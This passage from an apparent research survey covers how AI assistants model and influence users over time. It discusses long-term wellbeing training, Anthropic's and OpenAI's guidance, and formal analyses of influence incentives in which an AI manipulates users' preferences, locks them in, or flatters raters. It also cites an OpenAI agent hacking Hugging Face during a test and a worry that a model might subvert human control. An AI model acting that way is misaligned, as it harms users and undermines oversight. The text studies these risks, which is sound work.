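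Drawing up a list of approved models is easier than enforcing it. The system or its operators would need to reliably notice whenever it started to model a person, including when it modelled anything that people partly affect. For example, the arrival time of Alice's burger depends on traffic, which depends on drivers, some of whom are in a hurry to get home. The system would have to use only approved models for the drivers, and continue to do so after any changes it made to itself. Yudkowsky's alternative is a system that doesn't improve itself, whose algorithms people fully understand, and whose operators approve each new subject. He notes that this would take a lot of vigilance if the system tried to open a new area of human modelling every second.

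Yudkowsky allows for a possible exception. The system might have a better model of some of its programmers' intentions, provided the model wasn't good enough for the system to manipulate them psychologically. Of everything in these proposals, this comes closest to something an assistant's designers could attempt. They might permit a model of Alice that covers her allergies, her budget and how long she likes her answers, but not one that covers what makes her give in. The memory settings in current products don't do this, because they mostly limit what a system stores, while Yudkowsky's list would limit what it may infer, even from the current message.

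An unsigned comment on the page argues that the idea deserves little thought until more urgent ones run out. The commenter would be shocked if people accepted such a massive loss of usefulness for safety. The commenter also argues that if developers had an AI under control except when it started thinking about people, that would be "a super scary bug", a sign of a deep problem that would also show up in some other way. Garrabrant's point about inspection partly answers the objection about the bug, because it requires only that people can't yet tell whether the system is waiting for a chance to misbehave. It doesn't address the loss of usefulness, which would remove most of what a personal assistant offers.

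## Arguments for attending to users' long-term interests

Several groups of researchers now argue that companies train assistants on what people like at the moment they read a reply, and that this harms users later. Their concern is nearly the opposite of that of Christiano, Kumar and Garrabrant, who worried about systems that aim too far ahead or know people too well.

### What an immediate rating misses

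Much of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare candidate replies and the training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, object that this treats what users prefer in the moment as a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time. They work mostly at Google, and they call the problem "alignment myopia". (Safety researchers who propose myopic agents mean the same short horizon, but they regard it as a safeguard.)

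*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking an assistant about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. Telling the user that the other person is probably just busy is a fair answer the first time, and a rater who sees only that exchange will like it. Repeated over several weeks, the same answer can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the relationship, but raters who see only one exchange at a time won't mark it down. The harm builds up as it does when Alice's assistant soothes her worries about her health.

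Denton and colleagues sort the drawbacks into four groups, each with a corresponding benefit. In cognition, an assistant saves effort, but people lose skills that they stop practising. In a year-long study they cite, cancer specialists' productivity rose at first while the expertise they need to catch the AI's mistakes slowly eroded. In relationships, rehearsing a hard conversation with a chatbot can give someone the confidence to have it, but constant affirmation gives them no practice at compromise and can make other people seem demanding.

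Emotional well-being follows a similar pattern. Comfort at any hour helps an anxious person tonight, but over months it may make them dependent on it and less able to wait for reassurance. The last group is agency and identity. People use chatbots to try out ideas about who they are, but someone who consults one instead of thinking things over may come to distrust their own judgement, or drift towards the chatbot's personality without noticing. Some of the harms also affect everyone. People who ask an assistant instead of working things out may add less to the shared knowledge that assistants themselves depend on.

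This evidence comes from other researchers' studies, and it doesn't show that short-horizon training caused the problems. A cancer specialist who leans on an accurate AI will lose practice however the company trained it. Denton and colleagues accept that current training methods are not the only cause, and that AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate social network. But they seem right on the narrower point that an immediate rating can't separate good reliance from bad, because both feel helpful at the time.

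### What to measure, and what to train on

Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode that it optimises for long-term well-being. They would keep ordinary training for tasks such as coding and summarising, where users can judge the result immediately. In the new mode, the provider would ask willing users questions days or weeks after a conversation, such as whether they regret what they did and whether they are closer to their goals. Studies could add established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Providers would use the answers to evaluate models at first, and would train on them only once researchers had validated them.

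Training on such answers is hard because they are few and arrive late. If Alice says in September that she regrets her summer, it is unclear which of several hundred replies the training should discourage. The least demanding solution Anderson and colleagues offer is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user live with ambiguity or keeping comfort separate from agreement. Someone would still have to check whether these features lead to better outcomes.

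A costlier solution is to train a second model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out, and to reward each reply according to how the prediction moves. The standard way of doing this is called potential-based shaping. A reply that takes the conversation from state s to state s′ earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the predicted outcome and γ is a discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count fully. Take γ as 1 and fix Φ at zero when the conversation ends. The extra rewards then cancel along the way and always add up to −Φ at the starting state, whatever the assistant did in between. They speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. But as Anderson and colleagues point out, this only helps to assign credit, and people still have to specify what a good outcome is. Their most expensive option is to collect whole conversations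 with their eventual results and train the model to prefer those that ended in less regret or more clarity.

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, focus on how users change. They imagine a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. If all ten mentions come in one conversation, the user may just be exploring the subject, but one mention a week for ten weeks may point to something more serious. The amount of text is similar, so a system that tracks text but ignores dates could miss the difference.

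One proposal is to use psychologists' scales for traits and states such as loneliness, dependence, mental effort and personal values. Researchers would collect people's answers alongside long records of their conversations, and models would learn to estimate a person's scores from what the person writes, without a questionnaire. Developers could turn the results into rewards or constraints in training, and could also have a model change its behaviour during use when a user's score crosses a danger threshold.

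Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is far off. Scores that a model estimates from text may be weak approximations that hold only in one context, and a user who never mentions a symptom may still have it. Many of the scales also have a Western bias. Controlled trials can isolate a cause, but they usually last only weeks and the participants know that somebody is watching. Logs of ordinary use capture more natural behaviour but can't establish causes, and private companies own most of them. Simulated users cost little and expose nobody to harm, but their behaviour becomes unrealistic over long periods.

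Even if the measurements worked, the history of recommender systems, which Denton and colleagues review, is discouraging. Platforms found that clicks were a poor guide to what users wanted in the longer run, so they began to optimise for long-term value. But they mostly measured it as retention, and optimising for retention can make addictive use worse.

Asking users directly avoids that mistake but runs into the influence incentive. In Carroll and colleagues' worst case, Alice would be content and free of regret when surveyed in September, so she would give the assistant that had soothed her a high rating. A longer horizon makes this worse because the system has more time to change what she wants. Anderson and colleagues would put explicit limits on manipulation, and they also count progress towards goals as an outcome. That helps if the goals are the ones Alice set in January, before the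 assistant had influenced her. Her blood pressure would be an even better measure, because the assistant could not lower it just by talking to her.

It matters a good deal whether developers use long-term results to evaluate models or to train them. Comparing two releases by how their users are doing three months later selects only slightly for systems that make people say they are fine, whether or not they are, while rewarding a model for those results pushes it in that direction throughout training.

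### Protecting a person's options

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that an AI can understand its user's intentions perfectly, serve them honestly, and still do harm, because it also helps to form those intentions. A person with few and predictable wants is easier to satisfy, so a system could meet its aim by narrowing what its user wants. The user may not notice the loss, since people can feel in control when they aren't. Mitelut and colleagues therefore propose a separate aim that a system couldn't meet by changing what people want, which is to protect their long-term agency. By this they mean having several worthwhile goals to choose from in future and the means to reach them.

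They write a person's agency at time t as a sum over the goals then open to them:

F_t = Σ f(g_i,t)

Here f is the worth of goal i to the person's long-term well-being, including how achievable it is. A system that simply maximised this sum could let a large gain in one goal pay for the complete loss of another. To prevent this they score an action a by

K′(F_t, a) = Σ U_i(a) × f(g_i,t+1)

where U_i is 1 if the action leaves goal i at least as valuable as before, and a penalty factor ζ_i if it doesn't. A wider version sums over everyone the action affects. The system then picks the action with the highest total of expected human approval and this agency score.

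The formula adds no extra penalty when an action eliminates a goal, because the goal's worth is then zero, and zero times any penalty factor is still zero. If Alice has two goals worth 5 each, an action that raises one to 12 and eliminates the other scores 12, while leaving things alone scores 10, however large ζ is. Penalizing the size of the drop would fix this, so the error is in the algebra and doesn't undermine the idea.

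Mitelut and colleagues also ran small simulations. In one, a person chooses at random among four options that give rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100, with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%. Each option is worth 1 on average. An AI that kept a running estimate of each option's value from the results still favoured the third option 31% of the time and the fourth only 18%, purely because of how chance results moved its estimates.

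In the later simulations, the person's valuations could change. When they drifted at random for 10,000 steps, the person kept using all four options. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommended the option it estimated the person valued most. Each recommendation slightly raised that option's value to the person. The increase was only 1/200 the size of the random drift, but the person came to choose a single option. An AI with access only to the person's starting values narrowed the choices less. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift any value largely preserved the range of choices, a result Mitelut and colleagues call trivial.

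The narrowing follows from the feedback built into the simulation, so it is not evidence that real assistants have this effect. The simulation does show that even a small, steady push can outweigh random changes, because those changes partly cancel out while the push accumulates. An app that lists burgers first every evening would exert this kind of push.

Preserving agency is a sturdier aim than satisfying intent in at least one respect. If an AI soothed Alice until she no longer cared about her health, it would satisfy her new intentions, but this would count as the loss of a goal. However, preserving agency requires someone to work out how every action affects every goal, for her and for everyone else. Mitelut and colleagues say this task must increasingly fall to AI systems because people won't be able to do it. They even think it feasible that a truly safe AI that selected people's goals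 for them would serve their well-being better than one that pursued the goals they chose. For simplicity, they count only goals that promote well-being, so someone must first decide which goals qualify, including everyday ones such as eating a burger. As a practical substitute, they suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is much easier to agree on but doesn't help with everyday choices such as what to eat.

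### How much the assistant would need to know about Alice

These proposals ask for very different amounts of knowledge about a particular user.

| Proposal | What the company keeps | What the system infers | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each reply for helpful features (Anderson and colleagues) | Nothing about the user | Very little | One reply, though researchers pick the features for their later effects |
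| Follow-up questions (Anderson and colleagues) | The conversation and the user's later answers | Nothing beyond the answers | Days or weeks |
| Spotting a worsening pattern (Anderson and colleagues) | The user's history | Distress, dependence, repeated requests for reassurance | As long as the pattern takes to appear |
| Psychological scores from text (Mitchell and colleagues) | Dated conversations over months | Loneliness, values, loss of skill | Months or longer |
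| Agency scores (Mitelut and colleagues) | Whatever the estimate needs | Every goal open to the user, and what each action does to it | The person's long-term future |

An assistant could do much to serve users' long-term interests with general knowledge about people, even if it knew nothing about the individual user. Denton and colleagues base their case on findings about people in general, which a company can act on through training, without keeping a file on any user. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic similarly suggests that Claude can draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life to serve people's long-term well-being without imposing its own idea of the good. People generally see flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, moralising as disrespectful, and honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of care.

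An AI system can't tell from general knowledge what a user it doesn't know is trying to do. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks for a piece of code. If they don't want to learn how to write it, depending on Claude for it is fine, but it's different if they have said that they want to improve. The user can make this clear in one sentence. To recognize patterns that develop over weeks, the system needs a dated record.

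The case for looking after people's long-term interests mostly doesn't depend on a detailed model of each person. Developers can train a system on many people's long-term outcomes while keeping each stored profile short and limited mainly to what the user has asked for. The psychological scores are the exception. Garrabrant's worry about inspection applies most directly to them, since a system could use an estimate of Alice's loneliness either to protect her or to keep her talking.

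### The charge of paternalism

Anderson and colleagues say that people trust mentors and therapists partly for their willingness to say unwelcome things. They also mention parents who don't give a child sweets every time the child asks, but this comparison is patronizing when applied to an adult ordering a burger.

Their actual proposal is milder. Users would choose among three roles: a *concierge* that does as they ask, a *collaborator* that thinks with them, and a *coach* that challenges them. A coach would have to give brief reasons for any pushback and tie them to evidence or to the user's stated goals. The user could overrule it or leave coach mode at any time. Alice's coach could remind her of January and ask what had changed, but it would place the order if she insisted. Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and they want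 those audited too.

An optional coaching mode is a good answer to the worry about coercion, but the people who would gain most from it may be the least likely to switch it on. It also leaves open what should count as well-being, because someone at the company still has to choose the questionnaire that measures it. Denton and colleagues say that standards of well-being vary between cultures, and that developers must be explicit about whose welfare they are optimising, over what period, by which values, and who bears the burdens. They don't say how to make these choices.

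Developers already face criticism over the values they choose for their models. A writer at Lawfare calls the values in Anthropic's constitution aggressively "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) because the document puts so much weight on individual privacy, autonomy and well-being. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with its written rules, and changed some of the rules where they didn't. Such a survey can show whether a default is widely acceptable, but not what a particular user would want after thinking it over.

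An assistant that bases its pushback on goals the user has stated mostly avoids the need for the company or the public to decide what is good for the user. But it can offer little pushback when the stated goals are themselves the problem, such as when someone asks for help with a dangerous diet.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies ask their models to care about users' long-term interests, and both try to avoid paternalism. Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). It lists five things for Claude to attend to when it helps someone: what the person wants right now, the goal behind the request, standards the person would take for granted, their autonomy, and their well-being, including their long-term flourishing. If a user says their boss will fire them unless they fix some code,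 Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to mention it. If the user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should still try to do it their way.

Anthropic's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and should not foster engagement for its own sake. To apply the reflection test, Claude has to guess what a person would think after deliberating, which requires some long-range inference even where nothing is stored. The constitution leaves the weighing of the five considerations to judgement.

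On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The first is the foundation, and OpenAI describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can act well when instructions don't cover a situation.

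*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contains the passage most relevant to long-term modelling. In it, OpenAI rejects a model that follows instructions only literally or optimises for immediate approval, which is also what Denton and colleagues object to. OpenAI also rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond to more information or more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, it can point out that they may regret it. But the model may not act on a guess about the user's later choice as though they had already chosen.

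OpenAI's rule restricts how the model uses a prediction but still allows it to make one. It also fairly directly addresses the difficulty Wei Dai found in serving the preferences people would have on reflection. Even if the model is quite sure what Alice would conclude after a year's thought, it must still ask her.

A new part of the Spec covers memory and context. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping a user compare job offers may use a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets them correct it. The model shouldn't quietly slant its answers to suit what it knows about the user. Someone who has said they are a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court ruling unless they ask for a partisan view.

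One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles Alice's case. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and later asks it for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask one simple question and place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user orders cupcakes for their child's class, the model shouldn't ask.

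By that standard, Alice gets her burger after one question. The question makes her pause, which gives her January rule some force, but she can't bind herself any further. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and are of little help with difficult cases. A difficult case here would be a user who confirms an exception every night for a month. The model could keep asking the same question, stop asking, or point out that the user now makes an exception every night. The third option seems most faithful to someone who asked for help, and only that option requires a memory of the whole month.

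These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

### How deferential a model should be

The two documents have also revived the argument over corrigibility. In the discussion of a forum post titled *Claude's new constitution*, a commenter describes a choice between a virtuous AI and a corrigible one. Many people the commenter knows prefer OpenAI's approach, which the commenter describes as making models obey orders. They fear that Anthropic is training its models to have long-term goals, and that even with hard constraints, such a model could more easily conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good. A model that only follows its current instructions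 would not have that reason to subvert control. This argument is close to Christiano's case against agents that hold long-term values.

Anthropic's defence is partly about how training generalises. For example, if Claude were trained to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even where this doesn't help, it might learn that it is the kind of thing that puts protecting itself ahead of looking after people. Anthropic therefore prefers to cultivate judgement and explain its reasons, but it doesn't fully trust that judgement. It ranks support for human oversight above ethics because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values that no one has noticed. It wants Claude to accept a genuine request from Anthropic to pause or stop even when Claude disagrees, since stopping is rarely harmful.

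Following only a user's immediate instructions isn't obviously safe either. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* cites the case as an example of how a model can break rules while pursuing an assigned goal. The agent was working on a narrow task and had no theory of the greater good.

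Under the October Spec, the model should understand what people value and speak up when it disagrees, so the label of obeying orders also fits the Spec less well. The model should also support correction and shutdown, which Mowshowitz was glad to see. He still thinks OpenAI and Anthropic differ, perhaps increasingly. OpenAI writes rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character. In the same update, OpenAI cut back instructions for its models to love humanity and be curious, treating them as style guidance. Mowshowitz would have given them more weight.

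Whether a model defers to a user about what she eats is a separate question from whether it defers to a developer about shutdown. A model could give great weight to the user's future blood pressure and still stop as soon as someone told it to. Anthropic is betting that training can produce this combination. People who prefer OpenAI's approach doubt that a constraint will hold once the model has a reason to resist it.

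## What formal models show when an AI can change the preferences it serves

An assistant that Alice uses for two years will probably affect what she wants, whether or not its developers intend this. The instruction "serve the user's preferences" is then incomplete, because the assistant's behaviour helps determine which preferences it will later serve. Carroll and colleagues, whose example this is, built a mathematical framework for such cases and used it to work out what an AI would do under different definitions of serving someone well.

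### A reward function for each state of mind

The framework extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a system that makes a series of choices. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is the optimisation horizon. The reward function never changes, which suits a game like chess, where the aim stays the same throughout.

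A Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds a person whose judgements can change. It has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S and A are the states and actions, as before. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person judges the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ. T gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together, so a single action can change both the world and the person.

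Any of these reward functions can score any step, even one at which the person is in a different state of mind. For example, Alice's January reward function can score the burger in June. A DR-MDP gives several scores for the same event but no rule for choosing between them, so the designer has to add one, and deciding which rule to add is the hard part. Carroll and colleagues prove that once the rule is chosen, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP with one fixed reward function, provided each state also records the history so far.

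### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show a user called Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state of mind. Bob judges the two actions very differently depending on which state he is in:

| Who is judging | The AI does nothing | The AI influences Bob |
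|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob thinks the AI should never show him this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob thinks it always should, even if he stopped being one. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

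A natural way to settle the matter is to let Bob judge each step as he is at that step. This gives the real-time reward objective:

U_RT = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to this, because they count clicks, which reflect what the user is like at the time. Bob starts in his natural state, so the first act of influence lowers the total by 100 and each later one raises it by 100.

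| Horizon | Never influence Bob | Always influence Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 steps | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the AI does best by leaving Bob alone. With three, it does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him that way. Mixed plans do worse (waiting one step and then influencing him twice earns only 10). Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H and constant influence earns 100H − 200, so the gap keeps growing. (A table in the paper's appendix lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, but this is a slip, since the main text and the arithmetic both put the threshold at three steps.)

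Lowering Bob's first score from −100 to −1,000, to reflect how much he might hate the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, only delays the change, and influence becomes optimal at 13 steps. Natural Bob could keep lowering his score as the horizon grows so that influence is never optimal, but influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response, with no obvious stopping point. The objective also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which philosophers and economists dispute.

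Carroll and colleagues test the intuition that natural Bob is right by comparing him with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when tired, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Her reward functions have exactly the same values as Bob's, yet many people would side with natural Bob in his case and energised Diana in hers. A formula that uses only those values cannot give both answers, so whatever makes the influence acceptable for Diana and not for Bob has to come from outside the reward functions.

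### Holding people to their first preferences

Another option is to judge every step by the preferences the person had at the start:

U_IR = Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Carroll and colleagues call this the initial reward objective. A developer might arrive at this objective by learning what a user wants and then training a system to maximise that over long conversations. The objective seems safer, because the AI gains nothing by making its user easier to please later. If Bob starts out in his natural state, the AI leaves him alone.

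But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one. If he recovers, the AI's best policy is to influence him to become one again, whatever he now says. This is preference lock-in, which the paper calls "reward lock-in". A therapy chatbot that learned its goals from a client with unhealthy patterns of thought could similarly keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them. Retraining the system from time to time may not help, because a user whose preferences it has locked in may ask for more of the same.

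An AI that maximizes initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing that ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and scores every step at −10. The best policy, judged by his original ambition, is still to make him a poet and keep encouraging him. Changing the numbers can make him arbitrarily miserable without changing the best policy.

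In a variant of the cooking game Overcooked, both objectives give a robot bad incentives when it helps a human player. The player enjoys a task more each time they do it, and a soup needs three onions but only one plate. Suppose the player starts out caring only about plates. Under real-time reward, the robot has an incentive to block the plates until the player switches to onions and learns to like them, since there are more onions to deliver. Under initial reward, it has an incentive to keep the player from ever picking up an onion, in case they enjoy it.

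Treating preferences as fixed also fails when the AI has to infer them. Stuart Armstrong's earlier post *Heroin model* describes an AI that can force heroin on a person. The AI treats the person's preferences as a historical fact that it can't change, and it assumes that people act rationally on what they want. At first it suspects that heroin is bad, so it does nothing. Then it learns that someone forced to take heroin will desperately seek more, while someone left alone will mildly avoid it. Because it assumes people are rational, it concludes that the person must strongly want heroin in the case where it forces heroin on them. It therefore does so, believing that it is satisfying a preference they had all along.

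In this example, better prediction makes the AI behave worse, and the length of the horizon is irrelevant because the AI makes only one choice. A commenter called Jessica pointed out that the person never chooses whether the AI forces heroin on them, so their behaviour can't show how good that outcome is compared with being left alone. Armstrong had assumed that strong craving is evidence of a large reward, but an AI with different starting assumptions could draw the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour. This weakens the claim that such an AI will manipulate people, but it offers little reassurance if whether the AI does so depends on an assumption that no observation can correct.

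Lock-in can even happen when the AI isn't optimising anything over time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a user whose assistant acts on a slightly outdated picture of the user's values, and so pulls the user back towards it. In the simplest version, for a single user, two equations describe the process:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

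V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's model of them, and E for the values that would best suit the user's circumstances. The strength of the assistant's pull is α, the speed at which the user learns from experience is w, and the speed at which the assistant updates its model is λ. If circumstances change at a steady rate v, the user ends up behind them by

v(α + λ) / (λw)

With the simulations' default settings (α and λ at 0.1, w at 0.05), the user trails by 40 steps' worth of change, compared with 20 if the assistant exerts no pull. The lag falls to 24 steps if the assistant updates its model five times as fast, and rises to 220 if it updates at a tenth of the default speed.

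Tomašev and colleagues prove that, in this model, a stronger pull always increases the total error. They also describe a "trust trap", in which a user and an assistant become outdated together and neither prompts the other to change. This happens because users in the model rely on an assistant as long as its picture of them matches their values. Flattery makes the trap worse by hiding any remaining mismatch.

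The theorem depends heavily on the setup, in which the assistant always pulls the user backward and E is by definition the right place to be. Somebody who resists a bad social change counts as badly adapted, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such resistance is sometimes a moral necessity. They propose that the assistant pull less and learn faster whenever the user is far from E, but it would then have to know what values the user ought to have. The result about updating is more useful. It is evidence against a stale profile, such as one that still lists the diet Alice gave up in March, but much weaker evidence against a long-lived profile that the assistant keeps current.

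### Why changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem

Whether an AI has influenced someone depends on how they would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare each policy with an inaction policy, under which the AI always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states they pass through. An objective creates an influence incentive if *every* optimal policy does this, even as a side effect. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether a shorter horizon removes such incentives, and Carroll and colleagues explain why there were examples supporting each side.

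A longer horizon lets a system influence users in more ways. If it takes ten conversations to change someone's mind about a diet, a system that plans only five conversations ahead can't carry out the plan during training or learn that it is beneficial. A longer horizon also gives the later gains from influence time to outweigh the initial loss, as it does with Bob.

They prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases. The person has two possible reward functions, a particular action switches them from one to the other, there is no way back, and nothing happens by chance. Suppose that the average real-time reward per step is higher in the long run after the switch than under the best policy that avoids it. Then, over a long enough horizon, every optimal policy makes the switch. The reason is that the cost of getting there is finite while the gain per step continues indefinitely,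 so any lasting advantage eventually outweighs it. (Bob can return to his natural state, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the arithmetic is the same.)

Short horizons can also cause problems, as clickbait shows. A misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned with later recommendations. A recommender with a horizon of one step chooses clickbait because the disillusionment comes after that step. With a longer horizon, it accounts for the lost clicks and chooses proper news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon can also reward addictive use, as with platforms that optimise for retention.

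There may not be a single threshold either. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the AI can't influence the person at all with a horizon of one step. With two to five steps it can, but doing so isn't optimal. Influence is optimal from six to fifteen steps and stops being optimal at sixteen, because its benefits fade. In an even more contrived example, influence is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one. Real systems are unlikely to follow such strange patterns, but a developer can't assume that a system that behaves well with horizons of a day and a year will also behave well with a horizon of a month.

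An AI with a short horizon can also exploit users without changing their preferences. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that each day picks, from 1,000 new videos, the one the user is most likely to watch to the end. Users respond both to things they value, such as the story, and to tricks, such as cliffhangers, but they benefit only from the things they value.

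In Gorman and Armstrong's model, a system that knew everything about its users got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose the videos users would like best got them to finish about 46% and left them better off. A system that initially knew only users' preferences did the least harm at first, and one that knew only their weaknesses did the most, but both learned the rest from what people watched and ended up with similar results. Whether users lose overall depends on the value the model assigns to their alternatives. The similar results matter more for anyone who wants to limit what a system knows about its users, because the limit loses its effect over time if the system keeps learning and its goal stays the same.

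### Eight ways to decide which preferences count

Since no horizon is safe in general, Carroll and colleagues turn to the objective itself, and compare eight.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | It pays to change people so that they give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything that happened | The AI can do anything to them if they approve afterwards |
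| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Lock-in, and sometimes a push towards a life they come to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The judgements they would have had at each step without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on that path, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop | Often allows little beyond inaction |
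| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could have | Often allows only inaction |

Several of these objectives resemble current practice. Under standard RLHF, raters judge a reply after reading it, which is close to final reward. A model can then score higher by flattering raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Under final reward, converting Bob is optimal even with a horizon of one step, because his changed preferences determine the score. Serving a person's preferences on reflection is a form of privileged reward. Wei Dai worried that an AI might get those preferences wrong. Derek's case shows that an AI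 could also get them right and still turn him into someone who rejects them.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal and the most cautious of the eight. ("UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable".) A policy π qualifies only if each of the person's possible reward functions scores it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

The AI then picks a qualifying policy that it can't improve for one reward function without making it worse for another. This allows a tutor to change what a student enjoys, for example, if the student would approve both before and after. But natural Bob loses 110 points every time the AI influences him instead of doing nothing, so only inaction qualifies for him. Inaction is also the only option for tired Diana, so her trainer would never speak to her.

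Even this rule can allow an AI to frighten someone into changing his preferences. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he wants to, so if the AI frightens him about dehydration, he can be made to aim for three and drink two. ParetoUD allows this because two units are better than one according to every set of preferences he could have. But he is now anxious, and his own score at each step has fallen from −1 to −5. The rule doesn't count the anxiety because it comes with the new preferences. The frightened man is equally anxious whether he drinks one unit or two, so the anxiety cancels out when he compares them.

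The eight objectives fail in related ways. If the AI can affect the preferences used to evaluate it, it gains by affecting them. If the designer fixes those preferences in advance, the AI serves them even after the person's preferences have changed, or in ways that cause them to change. Forbidding any influence, or requiring all of a person's possible selves to agree to it, avoids both problems but rules out most of the help an assistant is meant to give. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are still mildly optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having settled these theoretical questions.

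### Capping how far an assistant can shift its user

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and that this influence isn't bad in itself. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being, subject to several limits. One limit, bounded influence, restricts how far the system may shift the user's preferences and is also meant to restrict how fast.

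The limit compares the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. At each time t, it measures the distance d between the user's expected preferences under the two:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

A policy is acceptable only if

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

B is a budget for total influence over the whole period, and δ_max is supposed to limit how fast that influence occurs. With a budget of zero and inaction as the baseline, the rule is close to constrained real-time reward. A larger budget has an advantage over an outright ban because it gives the assistant room to be useful.

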